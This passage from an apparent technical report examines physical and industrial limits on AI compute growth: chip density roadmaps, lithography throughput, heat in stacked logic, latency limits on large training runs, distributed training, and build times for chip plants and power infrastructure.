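| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The dimensions planned for chip generations from "2 nanometres" to "0.3 nanometres" would raise transistor density 3.2-fold in twelve years, doubling it about every seven years. Moore's law, the industry's old rule of thumb, was that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If the generations' names were real lengths, density would rise about 44-fold.

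TSMC's plans are consistent with this. It expects A14 to pack logic 1.23 times as densely as N2, almost exactly what imec's dimensions imply. For a typical chip, which also contains memory and analogue circuits, it expects a 1.2-fold gain over about three years. TSMC (2026) plans to follow A14 with A13 in 2029, saving another 6% of area.

The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while density grows only 6–10% a year. Density gains of 10% a year would supply about a tenth of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from more wafers, better designs and shorter number formats.

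Earlier roadmaps gave earlier dates for the end of shrinking. IRDS engineers once expected it in about 2024, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, and the 2020 IRDS roadmap moved the date to around 2028. The expected final size has changed much less than the date, with imec's 39 nanometres for 2038 close to the 38 that IRDS gave in 2020.

Finer wires also require better lithography, the process that prints a chip's pattern with light. The smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print is 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture, though SemiWiki describes this formula as only a starting point. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Dutch company ASML use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. At the present aperture of 0.33, their theoretical limit is 10.2 nanometres, but in practice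 they print 13. The new "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55, which gives a theoretical limit of 6.1 nanometres and 8 in practice.

Intel received the first High-NA machine in December 2023, and a second-generation one passed its acceptance tests in December 2025. Intel plans to use them for its 14A node from 2027–28. TSMC has no plans to use them for any node through 2029, mainly because of their cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). For A3, imec thinks manufacturers may need a wider aperture of 0.75, which no machine yet has.

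### Stacking, and the heat it traps

After A10, most of the density gain in imec's plan comes from building upwards. Logic uses two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) puts one on top of the other. In 2024, TSMC built a working CFET inverter, the simplest logic circuit, at a gate pitch of 48 nanometres. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* projects that the design will enter production at A7. Stacking could also let SRAM cells shrink again. TSMC also plans to offer stacks of complete A14 chips in 2029.

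Flash memory shows how far stacking can go when heat is not an obstacle. Flash chips had 96 layers in volume production by 2020, and Asterisk magazine reports that Samsung expected to reach 1,000 by 2030. Flash keeps its data without power, and only a few of its cells work at any moment, so it produces little heat. Manufacturers can also etch one hole through many layers and fill it, so they do not have to print each layer separately.

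Logic layers give off heat all the time, and all of it has to leave through the same outer surface. Ten layers that each produce 100 watts per square centimetre need a cooler that removes 1,000. Heat must also get out of the stack. Suppose 10 micrometres of wiring and bonding material, with a thermal conductivity of 1 watt per metre per kelvin, separates each layer from the next. The heat of one layer then makes a temperature difference of 10 °C across one such gap. The gap nearest the cooler carries the heat of every layer behind it, so with n layers the total difference is

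10 °C × n(n − 1)/2

The temperature difference is 10 °C for two layers, 60 °C for four and 450 °C for ten. Better materials or cooling from both sides would reduce it, but it would still grow roughly with the square of the number of layers.

Slower clocks are one way out. IRDS calculated that chips in 2034 could run at an average of only 0.8 gigahertz if they gave off no more heat per unit of area than in 2020, although their transistors could manage 2.9. The general rule is that

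FLOP/s per cm² of cooled surface = watts removed per cm² × FLOP per joule

and the number of layers does not appear in it. Stacking helps if it raises efficiency, for example by shortening wires or by letting many slow transistors run at a low voltage. Otherwise the extra layers have to stand idle much of the time.

Chip cooling today is far from any physical limit. An H100 gives off at most about 86 watts of heat per square centimetre of chip. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford removed 790 watts from a square centimetre by pumping water through narrow channels in the silicon.

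### Why lithography is fast

Making small things quickly is a separate problem from making them work. An EUV machine shines light on a mask that carries the pattern of one layer of a chip, and mirrors project a reduced copy onto the wafer. ASML's NXE:3800E processes 230 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 4 × 10^14 squares that are 13 nanometres on a side, so the machine prints about 27 trillion of them a second.

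The alternative is to draw the pattern directly with a beam or a sharp tip, one point after another. In the mid-1990s Donald Tennant compared many such tools and found that the area A they could write each second depended on their resolution R as

A = k × R^5

with k at about 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second in 1995. Semiconductor Engineering's *Does Tennant's Law apply to Optical Lithography?* divides the exponent into two parts. Each point covers an area proportional to R², and the number of points a tool can write per second is proportional to R³, because small features take more care. Halving the feature size therefore makes the work 32 times slower.

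Tennant's 1995 constant gives a writing speed of 1.6 million square nanometres a second at a resolution of 13 nanometres. A tool working at that speed would need about 1,400 years to write one layer of one wafer.

Current machines have far larger constants. The mask writer figures below are approximate and are for a machine that steers about 260,000 electron beams at once and takes around ten hours per mask. ASML rates its newest High-NA machine, the EXE:5200B, at about 175 wafers an hour.

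| Tool | Resolution | Area per second (nm²) | k (nm^-3 s^-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing, 1995 relation | 13 nm | 1.6 × 10^6 | 4.3 |
| Multi-beam mask writer | 20 nm | 4 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^5 |
| EUV, NXE:3800E | 13 nm | 4.5 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| High-NA EUV, EXE:5200B | 8 nm | 3.4 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^11 |

The mask writer's constant is about 0.5 per beam, somewhat below the 1995 figure, so the machine's speed comes entirely from using many beams. Chip makers can accept ten hours for a mask because they then copy its pattern onto thousands of wafers.

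The throughput of the two EUV machines does not follow the fifth power of resolution. At a constant k, going from 13 to 8 nanometres would have cut throughput from 230 wafers an hour to 20. Semiconductor Engineering warned of roughly this drop for EUV, and its best case was a fall with the square of resolution, to 87 wafers an hour. The 8-nanometre machine is rated at 175, twice that best case. Tennant's relation describes one level of technology, and engineers have raised k with brighter light sources and faster mechanics.

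Halving the feature size takes about eight times as much light per unit of area if the edges of the printed lines must stay equally smooth. Factories may therefore need more light than the ratings assume, and so process fewer wafers.

### Placing atoms one at a time

Atomic precision is the end point of shrinking transistors. Atoms on a silicon surface sit in a square grid 0.384 nm apart, which gives 6.8 atoms per square nanometre, or 6.8 × 10^14 per square centimetre. A tool that placed a million atoms a second would take about 22 years to cover one square centimetre with a single layer. It would take 1.6 billion years to build a solid cubic centimetre of silicon, which has 5 × 10^22 atoms.

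To finish in a time t, the number of tools that must work in parallel is

number of tools = number of atoms / (atoms per second per tool × t)

Placing one layer of 6.8 × 10^14 atoms in a day, with each tool placing a million atoms a second, would take 6.8 × 10^14 / (10^6 × 86,400), or about 7,900 tools. Each would have a patch of surface 0.11 millimetres wide, which is enough for a very small machine. At one atom a second, it would take 7.9 billion tools, each with a patch 113 nanometres wide, which is too small for any existing tool with its own motor and control.

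If tools cover the whole surface, the time needed to fill it is the time one tool takes to fill its own patch. A larger surface therefore needs more tools but not more time. Smaller tools can finish sooner because they have less area to fill and can move faster. Making enough of them is a separate problem, and some proposals rely on machines that copy themselves.

In practice, placing atoms one at a time is much slower than a million atoms a second. In 1989 Don Eigler's team at IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took about a day. At that pace a square centimetre of silicon would take some 50 billion years. In 2016 researchers in Delft arranged gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms to make a memory of about 8,000 bits. A computer controlled the tip, but writing a block of 64 bits took minutes, so the rate was still below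 one atom a second.

Tennant's relation gives a similar figure. With a resolution (R) of 0.384 nanometres and the 1995 constant, a tool covers 0.036 square nanometres a second, or one silicon atom about every four seconds.

The Delft memory used about 1.3 square nanometres per bit, some 20,000 times less than TSMC's N2 SRAM, but it had to stay in a vacuum at 77 K. In 2012 a group in Sydney built a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. The group used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to remove hydrogen atoms from chosen places on a silicon surface, then let in a gas that supplied the phosphorus. The transistor worked only near absolute zero.

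Chemistry can place atoms quickly when every spot gets the same treatment. Growing a single layer of silicon from gas across a 300-millimetre wafer puts about 5 × 10^17 atoms in position at once. Manufacturers use this kind of growth to control the thickness of nanosheets almost to the atom. But the gas reaches the whole surface equally, so it cannot form the pattern of a circuit. Patterning is the slow step, and a mask does it for a whole chip at a time.

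### Limits of a method and limits of physics

If a limit depends on a property of one tool or material, a different tool or material may get past it. The optical limit depends on wavelength and aperture and applies to a single exposure, so manufacturers already print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that thermal noise makes gates shorter than 4–5 nanometres unreliable, but notes that the figure depends on the semiconductor. Researchers at Tsinghua University have since used graphene and molybdenum disulfide to make a transistor with a gate 0.34 nanometres long.

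A single working device can disprove a claimed minimum size, but it is weak evidence that such devices can be mass-produced. The Tsinghua gate is the edge of a graphene sheet, and the transistor around it is far larger. The relevance of such a device to future density depends on how its whole footprint, operating temperature and manufacturing speed compare with those of an ordinary chip.

Other limits apply whichever tool is used. A reliable switch at room temperature needs an energy barrier well above thermal noise, and electrons tunnel through any barrier that is thin enough. Matter comes in atoms, and all heat has to leave through a surface. The 40-nanometre gate pitch comes from the room that silicon transistors need for contacts and insulation, so it is a limit of the present method rather than one of these general limits.

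A limit of this kind can still last for decades. Research on EUV lithography began in the 1980s, and chip makers first used it in volume production around 2019. Channels one molecule thick could replace silicon, but imec does not expect to finish developing them until 2046, according to Wccftech. Forecasts for the 2030s should therefore use the density in the roadmaps, though density could go higher over the next century.

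## What the speed of light does to large computers

Because transistor density now rises slowly, most of the growth in AI computing has to come from adding chips. More chips occupy more space, and signals take longer to cross it. Latency is the delay between sending a signal and receiving it, including the handling time at both ends. Engineers can shorten the handling time, but no signal travels faster than light.

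### Distances and delays

Light covers 16 centimetres in one tick of the H100's 1.83-gigahertz clock. If a chip has to send a request and receive the answer within one tick, the component that answers can be at most 8 centimetres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so they take about 5 microseconds per kilometre.

| Trip through fibre | Distance | Delay | H100 clock ticks |
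|---|---|---|---|
| Across a rack | 2 m | 10 nanoseconds | 18 |
| Across a large hall | 200 m | 1 microsecond | 1,800 |
| Between distant cities | 1,000 km | 5 milliseconds | 9 million |
| Halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 100 milliseconds | 180 million |

The H100 is about 2.9 centimetres wide, and light could cross it in less than a fifth of a tick. Electrical signals on a chip are much slower. Markov (2014) explains in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that metal wires can be fast or densely packed but not both, because thin wires have more resistance and thick ones interfere more with their neighbours. Designers therefore insert amplifiers, called repeaters, along long wires. By Markov's count, repeaters made up 50–80% of all logic gates in high-performance chips in 2014.

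### How delay grows with the number of processors

Suppose N processors, each with volume v, fill a ball of radius R. Their total volume is Nv = (4/3)πR³, so

R = (3Nv/4π)^(1/3)

The time a signal needs to cross the machine grows as the cube root of the number of processors. With a thousand times as many processors, the delay is ten times longer.

A solid ball of processors would overheat, however. If each one gives off P watts and the surface can carry away φ watts per square metre, then NP = 4πR²φ and

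R = √(NP/4πφ)

If cooling limits the number of processors, that number can grow only in proportion to the computer's surface area, so the signal delay across the computer grows as the square root of the number of processors. A thousand times as many processors make the delay 32 times longer. Pipes can bring coolant into the interior, but all of it has to enter and leave through the outer surface. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), a study of the fastest computation a region of space can sustain, finds that surface area limits the speed of all ordinary computers in the same way. Reversible computers do better, because their speed can grow with the square root of area times volume, or R^(5/2) for a computer of radius R. A thousandfold rise in computing speed would then lengthen the delay 16-fold.

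Wiring makes a machine's width grow as a square root as well, according to *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (2011). N wires of cross-section σ running across a machine of width R fill a volume of about σNR. That volume cannot exceed R³, so R must be at least about √(σN). The width of a data centre grows as the square root of the number of chips for a simpler reason: its racks are spread over a floor. If a rack of 72 chips and its share of the aisle take up 3 square metres, a million chips need a hall about 200 metres on a side.

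Delay also limits how much a job can gain from extra processors. In a time t, a result can depend only on processors within a distance ct, where c is the speed of light. In d dimensions the number of such processors is proportional to t^d, and each can do a number of operations proportional to t. The total number of operations T that can contribute to the result is therefore proportional to t^(d+1) at most, which means that

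t ≥ constant × T^(1/(d+1))

Fisher (1988) proved this bound in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, along with similar ones based on the space that inputs and outputs take up. However many processors work on it, a job with 10,000 times as many operations takes at least ten times as long in a three-dimensional machine and at least 22 times as long in a flat one.

Programmers often hide latency by giving a processor other work while it waits. If a processor requests one number per tick and each answer takes 1,000 ticks, it needs enough memory to keep 1,000 requests open. In a larger machine, where answers take 10,000 ticks, it needs ten times as much memory, which makes the machine larger still. Bilardi and Preparata (1993) conclude in *Horizons of Parallel Computation* that latency hiding ultimately fails. They find that the only machines that can keep growing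 near the physical limits are those in which each module exchanges data with its neighbours, as in a square grid.

Some scientific programs are already close to these limits. *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium* (Karp, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) treats a computer as a uniform substance and adds up the time for arithmetic, for fetching data and for light to cross the machine. Enlarging the machine shortens the arithmetic and fetching but lengthens the crossing, so past a certain size a job would run faster on part of the machine. The paper finds that the fast Fourier transform, in which every output depends on every input, is rapidly approaching the point where light speed limits even denser supercomputers. Light speed constrains the multiplication of two n × n matrices less, because in the best case each result needs data from only 1/n of the machine's volume. This favours AI, since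 most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

### Four ways to split a training run

A language model consists of layers of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes through the layers in order. During training, the computer runs a batch of tokens forward through the layers, then works backward to calculate how each parameter should change. It updates the parameters and begins the next batch.

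*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can become before communication limits it. Developers can divide the work among chips in four ways.

| Method | What each chip receives | When chips have to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each matrix in a layer | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
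| Pipeline parallelism | A group of layers | When results pass to the next group |
| Expert parallelism | Some of a layer's "experts", which each process only some tokens | In every layer |

Large training runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, for example, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 chips (64 × 8 × 8). Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that combining methods saves communication because the chip count is the product of the degrees of parallelism, while the total communication is roughly the sum of what each method needs.

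Every method eventually runs short of work to divide. In a simple pipeline with p stages, the last stage waits while the first piece of the batch passes through the others. If the developer cuts the batch into m pieces, the share of time each chip spends idle is

(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

With eight stages, chips are idle 64% of the time if there are four pieces and 18% if there are 32. Newer schedules can remove this idle time if there are about twice as many pieces as stages. But smaller pieces mean smaller matrix multiplications, and a chip needs large ones to stay busy. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers has to multiply matrices of about 900 × 900 or larger, or it will spend more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them.

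### Steps that have to wait for each other

The layers and updates in training have to be computed in order, because each layer needs the output of the one before it and each update starts from the parameters that the previous update produced. Extra chips can shorten each step, but every step still takes at least as long as the latency.

Larger batches reduce the number of updates, because the run gets through its tokens in fewer steps. Each batch is a sample of the training data, and the computer uses it to estimate the direction in which to change the parameters. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate, but once the estimate is good enough, more tokens add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

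progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale is the batch size at which an update makes half of the maximum progress. Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the noise scale to the noise scale multiplies progress per update by 5.5, but another tenfold increase multiplies it by only 1.8. Researchers call the batch size at which returns start to diminish the critical batch size, and in this formula it equals the noise scale.

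The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. How fast it grows is the main uncertainty in the calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2024 that it rises with roughly the cube root. If compute rises by a factor of ten billion, batches become about 46 times larger under the first rule and about 1,900 times larger under the second.

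### The latency limit

A simplified calculation shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each update takes one forward and one backward pass through them, at 10 microseconds per layer in each pass. Each batch has 4 million tokens, as it did for GPT-3, and the run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute.

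1. One update takes at least 100 × 2 × 10 microseconds = 2 milliseconds.
2. The run has time for 7.8 × 10^6 / 0.002 = 3.9 × 10^9 updates.
3. These updates cover 3.9 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^6 = 1.6 × 10^16 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has 7.8 × 10^14 parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run uses 6 × 7.8 × 10^14 × 1.6 × 10^16 = 7 × 10^31 FLOP.

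In general form, this is

maximum compute = 0.075 × (batch size × run time / (layers × latency per layer))²

The square appears because a run that has time to process twice as many tokens can also train a model twice as large. Doubling the batch or halving the latency therefore raises the limit fourfold.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive a similar formula. They count two matrix multiplications per layer and allow 9 microseconds for each, which lowers the limit to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A run that also keeps its chips busy can reach only a ninth of that. They warn that the result could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, because the formula also squares errors in the inputs.

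### Where chips start to lose efficiency

The links between chips may be unable to carry enough data long before a run reaches the latency limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulate three-month runs on NVIDIA hardware and look for the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. NVLink in the table is NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, which at the time usually joined only the eight chips in a server.

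| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100, standard links | 2 × 10^28 |
| H100, all latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 |
| H100, NVLink between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| H100, NVLink between all chips and ten times lower latencies | 5 × 10^31 |
| H100, unlimited network bandwidth and ten times lower latencies | 9 × 10^31 |

These results are for models without mixture-of-experts layers. Faster links help far more when latency falls too, because otherwise latency becomes the bottleneck. The older A100 can handle slightly larger runs than the H100, since NVIDIA increased arithmetic speed more than link speed. The best links available in 2024 would have allowed efficient runs of about 10^30 FLOP. NVIDIA has since increased the number of chips in an NVLink group from 8 to 72, so the figure for standard H100 links is probably too low for current machines.

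Beyond the efficient range, extra chips still make a cluster faster if bandwidth is the bottleneck, but not if latency is. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so a cluster with a thousand times as many chips would still be 100 to 180 times as fast.

The dates below start from Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP, July 2025). They assume that the compute used in the largest training runs grows either fivefold a year, the past growth rate of training compute, or 2.5-fold a year, the past growth rate of leading clusters' performance.

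| Threshold | Compute relative to Grok 4 | At 5× a year | At 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling utilisation, H100 (2 × 10^28 FLOP) | 40× | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| Falling utilisation, best links of 2024 (10^30 FLOP) | 2,000× | early 2030 | late 2033 |
| Latency limit (2 × 10^31 FLOP) | 40,000× | early 2032 | early 2037 |

Cost may limit training runs before the speed of light does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecasts that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is ten times the H100 threshold, but faster links could easily support runs of that size.

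### How much of the delay is light

The speed-of-light delay is a small part of the 10 microseconds per layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100. Most of that time goes to starting and finishing the program that runs it. Sending one message over InfiniBand, a common network for supercomputers, takes about 1 microsecond, and combining results from eight chips over NVLink takes about 10 microseconds.

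| Part of a 10-microsecond step | Chips in one rack | Chips across a 200-metre hall |
|---|---|---|
| Light travel, there and back | 0.02 µs | 2 µs |
| Minimum time for a matrix multiplication | 4.5 µs | 4.5 µs |
| Switches, network protocols and other software | about 5.5 µs | about 3.5 µs |

For chips in the same rack, light travel accounts for 0.2% of the delay. Nearly all the rest comes from engineering, so the limit is mostly due to present methods. It may still last a long time because, according to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers can perhaps cut latency tenfold at most without a major change in technology. A tenfold cut would bring the delay down to a few times that of an ordinary memory access and raise the limit on compute a hundredfold.

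The time light takes to travel matters more in a machine large enough to reach the limit. Completing 7 × 10^31 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision would take about 1.3 billion NVIDIA Rubin chips. In racks on a single floor, they would fill a square more than 7 kilometres on a side, and a signal would take 37 microseconds to cross it. The run could still work if chips that share a layer sat close together, because only the exchange at the end of each update would then have to cross the whole site. A round trip would take 74 microseconds, which is less than 4% of a 2-millisecond update.

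Such a machine would draw about 4,200 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity output, so with present chips power would limit this run before latency did.

### Larger batches, shallower models and longer runs

Assumptions about how developers train models affect the limit even more than the hardware does. This table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the simplified calculation.

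| Change | Effect on the limit | New limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 63 million tokens instead of 4 million | 250 times higher | 2 × 10^34 |
| 50 layers instead of 100 | 4 times higher | 3 × 10^32 |
| Six months instead of three | 4 times higher | 3 × 10^32 |
| 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 25 times lower | 3 × 10^30 |

Larger batches are the most promising way past the limit, and developers already use them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. If batches can grow as fast as DeepSeek's 2024 results imply, utilisation on H100s would start to fall at 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues found slower growth, which Epoch AI says would put the threshold at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

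In the most favourable case, the latency limit could rise to 3 × 10^36 FLOP, which is too high to have any practical effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

Depth is harder to judge, because researchers have published little on how much worse a shallow model performs than a deep one of the same size. In a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, the number of layers grew roughly as the 0.27 power of the number of parameters. Extending this trend to 7.8 × 10^14 parameters gives about 920 layers instead of 100. Over the same range, the sixth-root rule would increase the batch about 25-fold, to 100 million tokens. The two changes largely cancel, but the limit would still be about seven times higher.

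Training runs rarely last more than six months, for the economic reason that rapid progress makes their hardware and methods outdated. If chips and methods improved more slowly, a run of several years would make more sense, and a three-year run would raise the limit 144-fold.

The last row of the table is a problem for developers, who often train a model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to use afterwards. Recent open models have been trained on up to 480 tokens for each parameter that is active at a time. More tokens require more updates, so such a run reaches the latency limit at a lower total compute.

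Even at 20 tokens per parameter, a run at the limit would need 16,000 trillion tokens. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training Epoch AI knows in detail, trained on just over 30 trillion tokens. Finding enough useful data might well be harder than reducing latency.

### Training across distant sites

Although latency of 10 microseconds can limit a training run, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) finds that a run spread across a continent is feasible, because data parallelism requires only one exchange per update.

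The study describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A fibre ring 4,800 kilometres long would connect them. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active for each token, and would train on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 30% utilisation, the run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

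Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which it extrapolates from a 2025 study by Bergsma and colleagues. The run then needs about 1.8 million updates, and each can take nearly 5 seconds. The exchange after each update has three parts:

- Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring.
- Switches add 28 microseconds per site, or less than a millisecond in total.
- Sending 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion parameters takes 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) a second.

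The total is about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of the time per update. Most of it comes from bandwidth. A link of 6 petabits a second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only about $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the computers about $150 billion.

Distance hardly matters with batches this large. Light would take 200 milliseconds to travel a 40,000-kilometre ring round the Earth, which is only about 4% of the time an update takes. With batches of 4 million tokens, however, each update could take only 17 milliseconds, and the signals would not get round the American ring in time. The result therefore depends on the extrapolated batch size, which is 17 times the largest that DeepSeek used for V3. It also assumes that developers have solved the communication problems inside each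 site.

Smaller tests support the idea that training can be split between sites. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA has trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites, because a distributed run has more points of failure and needs more permits. It expects them to use several sites when they cannot get enough power at one.

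At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, simple data parallelism would need 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek V3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Small companies such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have still trained models with billions of parameters over ordinary internet connections, using methods that send much less data.

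### Independent copies and single chains of thought

Much of the work in AI needs far less communication than the training described above. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. Separate copies of the model can make these attempts without communicating until they finish, so sites only have to share the results and receive new parameters from time to time. Models that generate training data or serve customers need even less coordination. Epoch AI notes that such work would take up much of a 10-gigawatt cluster in practice, and that it chose pure text training as the hardest case.

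Latency limits how fast a single copy of a model can generate text. This matters because many models now reason by writing a chain of thought before they answer. During training, the computer can process a text's tokens together because the whole text already exists. When a model writes new text, it must produce the tokens in sequence because each one depends on those before it. At 10 microseconds per layer, a model with 100 layers needs at least 1 millisecond per token, so a chain of a million tokens takes at least 17 minutes or so. Adding chips to run more chains at once does not shorten that time.

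This limit also comes mostly from engineering. If the only delay were light making one round trip across a 2-metre rack for each layer, a 100-layer model would take 2 microseconds per token and could write 500,000 tokens a second. A model with fewer layers would also be faster. Methods that guess several tokens ahead and check them together already speed up generation somewhat.

Long chains can slow reinforcement learning as well. If each update had to wait for an attempt of a million tokens, a three-month run would have time for only about 7,800 updates. Developers can avoid some waiting by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but those attempts then use slightly outdated parameters.

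Latency therefore limits the size of a single tightly connected training run and the speed of a single chain of thought. The world's total compute can still grow, because separate runs and separate copies can proceed independently. In the growth identity, latency can lower only utilisation, and only for work that needs frequent communication. Light speed would limit total compute only if machines spread far into space.

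## How fast chip plants, power and data centres can multiply with present methods

Total compute can grow only as fast as industry builds chips, power supply and data centres. Today people do much of that work, and projects wait for permits, parts and grid connections. These delays matter most for forecasts of the next few years. If AI could run industry by itself, many of these delays would disappear, and growth would depend on how quickly factories can build more factories.

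### Build times and waiting times

A wafer spends about 90 days in an advanced chip plant, according to Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Building the plant takes years. TSMC began work on its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took two years and eight months.

Advanced chip plants also need EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes. The company has sold 40 to 55 a year since 2021 and had sold roughly 330 in all by the end of 2025. At 50 a year, doubling that total would take more than six years. Newer machines process more wafers an hour, so printing capacity grows somewhat faster than the number of machines.

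AI chips also need stacks of fast memory. SK Hynix, a leading maker, announced in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its entire 2026 output. *The AI Cost Stack*, a post on an investor's blog, reports that two makers of the large hard drives used in data centres had also sold out for 2026.

A company can set up a data centre quickly if the building and the power are already there. xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in a disused factory in 122 days. Power equipment is harder to get. *The AI Cost Stack* puts the average wait for the transformers that connect generators to the grid at nearly three years, and reports that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have sold all the gas turbines they can make through 2029. Developers of American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National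 Laboratory.

| Step | Typical time at present |
|---|---|
| Processing a wafer in an advanced plant | 90 days |
| Fitting out an existing building as a data centre | 4 months at best |
| Building an ordinary factory | 1–2 years |
| Delivery of a large transformer | nearly 3 years |
| Building an advanced chip plant | 3–4 years |
| Delivery of a new gas turbine | 3 years or more |
| Connecting a new US power plant to the grid | about 5 years |

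Some of these figures reflect waiting time rather than production time. Binder estimates that a large transformer takes only about three months to make, so customers spend most of the three years in a queue. Demand has outrun capacity, but we can't infer from the queue how fast manufacturers could expand if they put all their effort into it.

### The slowest link at present

Forecasters have mostly ranked power as the tightest constraint. Epoch AI forecast that power would limit training runs in 2030 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, while chip production alone would allow about 9 × 10^29. It expected fast memory supply and chip-packaging capacity to limit chip production more than wafer supply would. In August 2026, *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter and so a weak source, similarly reported that ASML and TSMC were expanding while electricity, permits and construction held back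 data centres.

Money is a smaller obstacle to building chip plants than one might expect. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* finds that a plant costs little compared with what buyers already pay for AI hardware, and that Nvidia could afford to subsidise new generations of plants. The essay also explains that power became scarce suddenly because data centres had spent two decades using electrical infrastructure left over from the decline of American industry, and suppliers now have to expand.

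Companies have reason to hesitate before adding capacity because their factories may sit idle if demand falls, although they lose sales if they build too little. *The AI Cost Stack* quotes Barry Powell of Siemens on this dilemma.

Long lead times slow growth even when every supplier delivers on schedule. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* defines an AI model's lead time as the time from planning it to deploying it. A developer that rented less than $30 million worth of chips needed almost no lead time. Larger projects required buying chips, which involved long negotiations, and the largest now require new data centres and chip plants. A developer might wait for the results of one model before committing to another with ten times the compute. Its compute can then grow tenfold a year if each project takes one year, but only 2.2-fold a year (the cube root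 of ten) if each takes three.

Developers avoid part of this delay by ordering capacity before they know whether they will need it. Growth then depends on how much risk investors will accept, which can change within months, while the limits set by the production process are more stable.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

An economy that makes everything it needs, including its workers, can reinvest all of its output. The fastest it can grow by doing so is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it.

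An economy with one product shows the idea. Suppose that

- half of each year's output is used up as inputs, such as materials and energy
- producing one unit a year takes capital worth half a unit
- a tenth of the capital wears out every year.

Out of each unit of output, 0.5 goes to inputs and 0.05 replaces worn-out capital. That leaves 0.45 for new capital. The existing capital is 0.5, so the economy grows at 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 a year, and it doubles in 0.693/0.9 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. In general,

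g = (1 − a)/b − d

where a is the share of output used up as inputs, b is the capital needed per unit of yearly output and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If b were 1 instead of 0.5, growth would fall to 0.4 a year and doubling would take 21 months.

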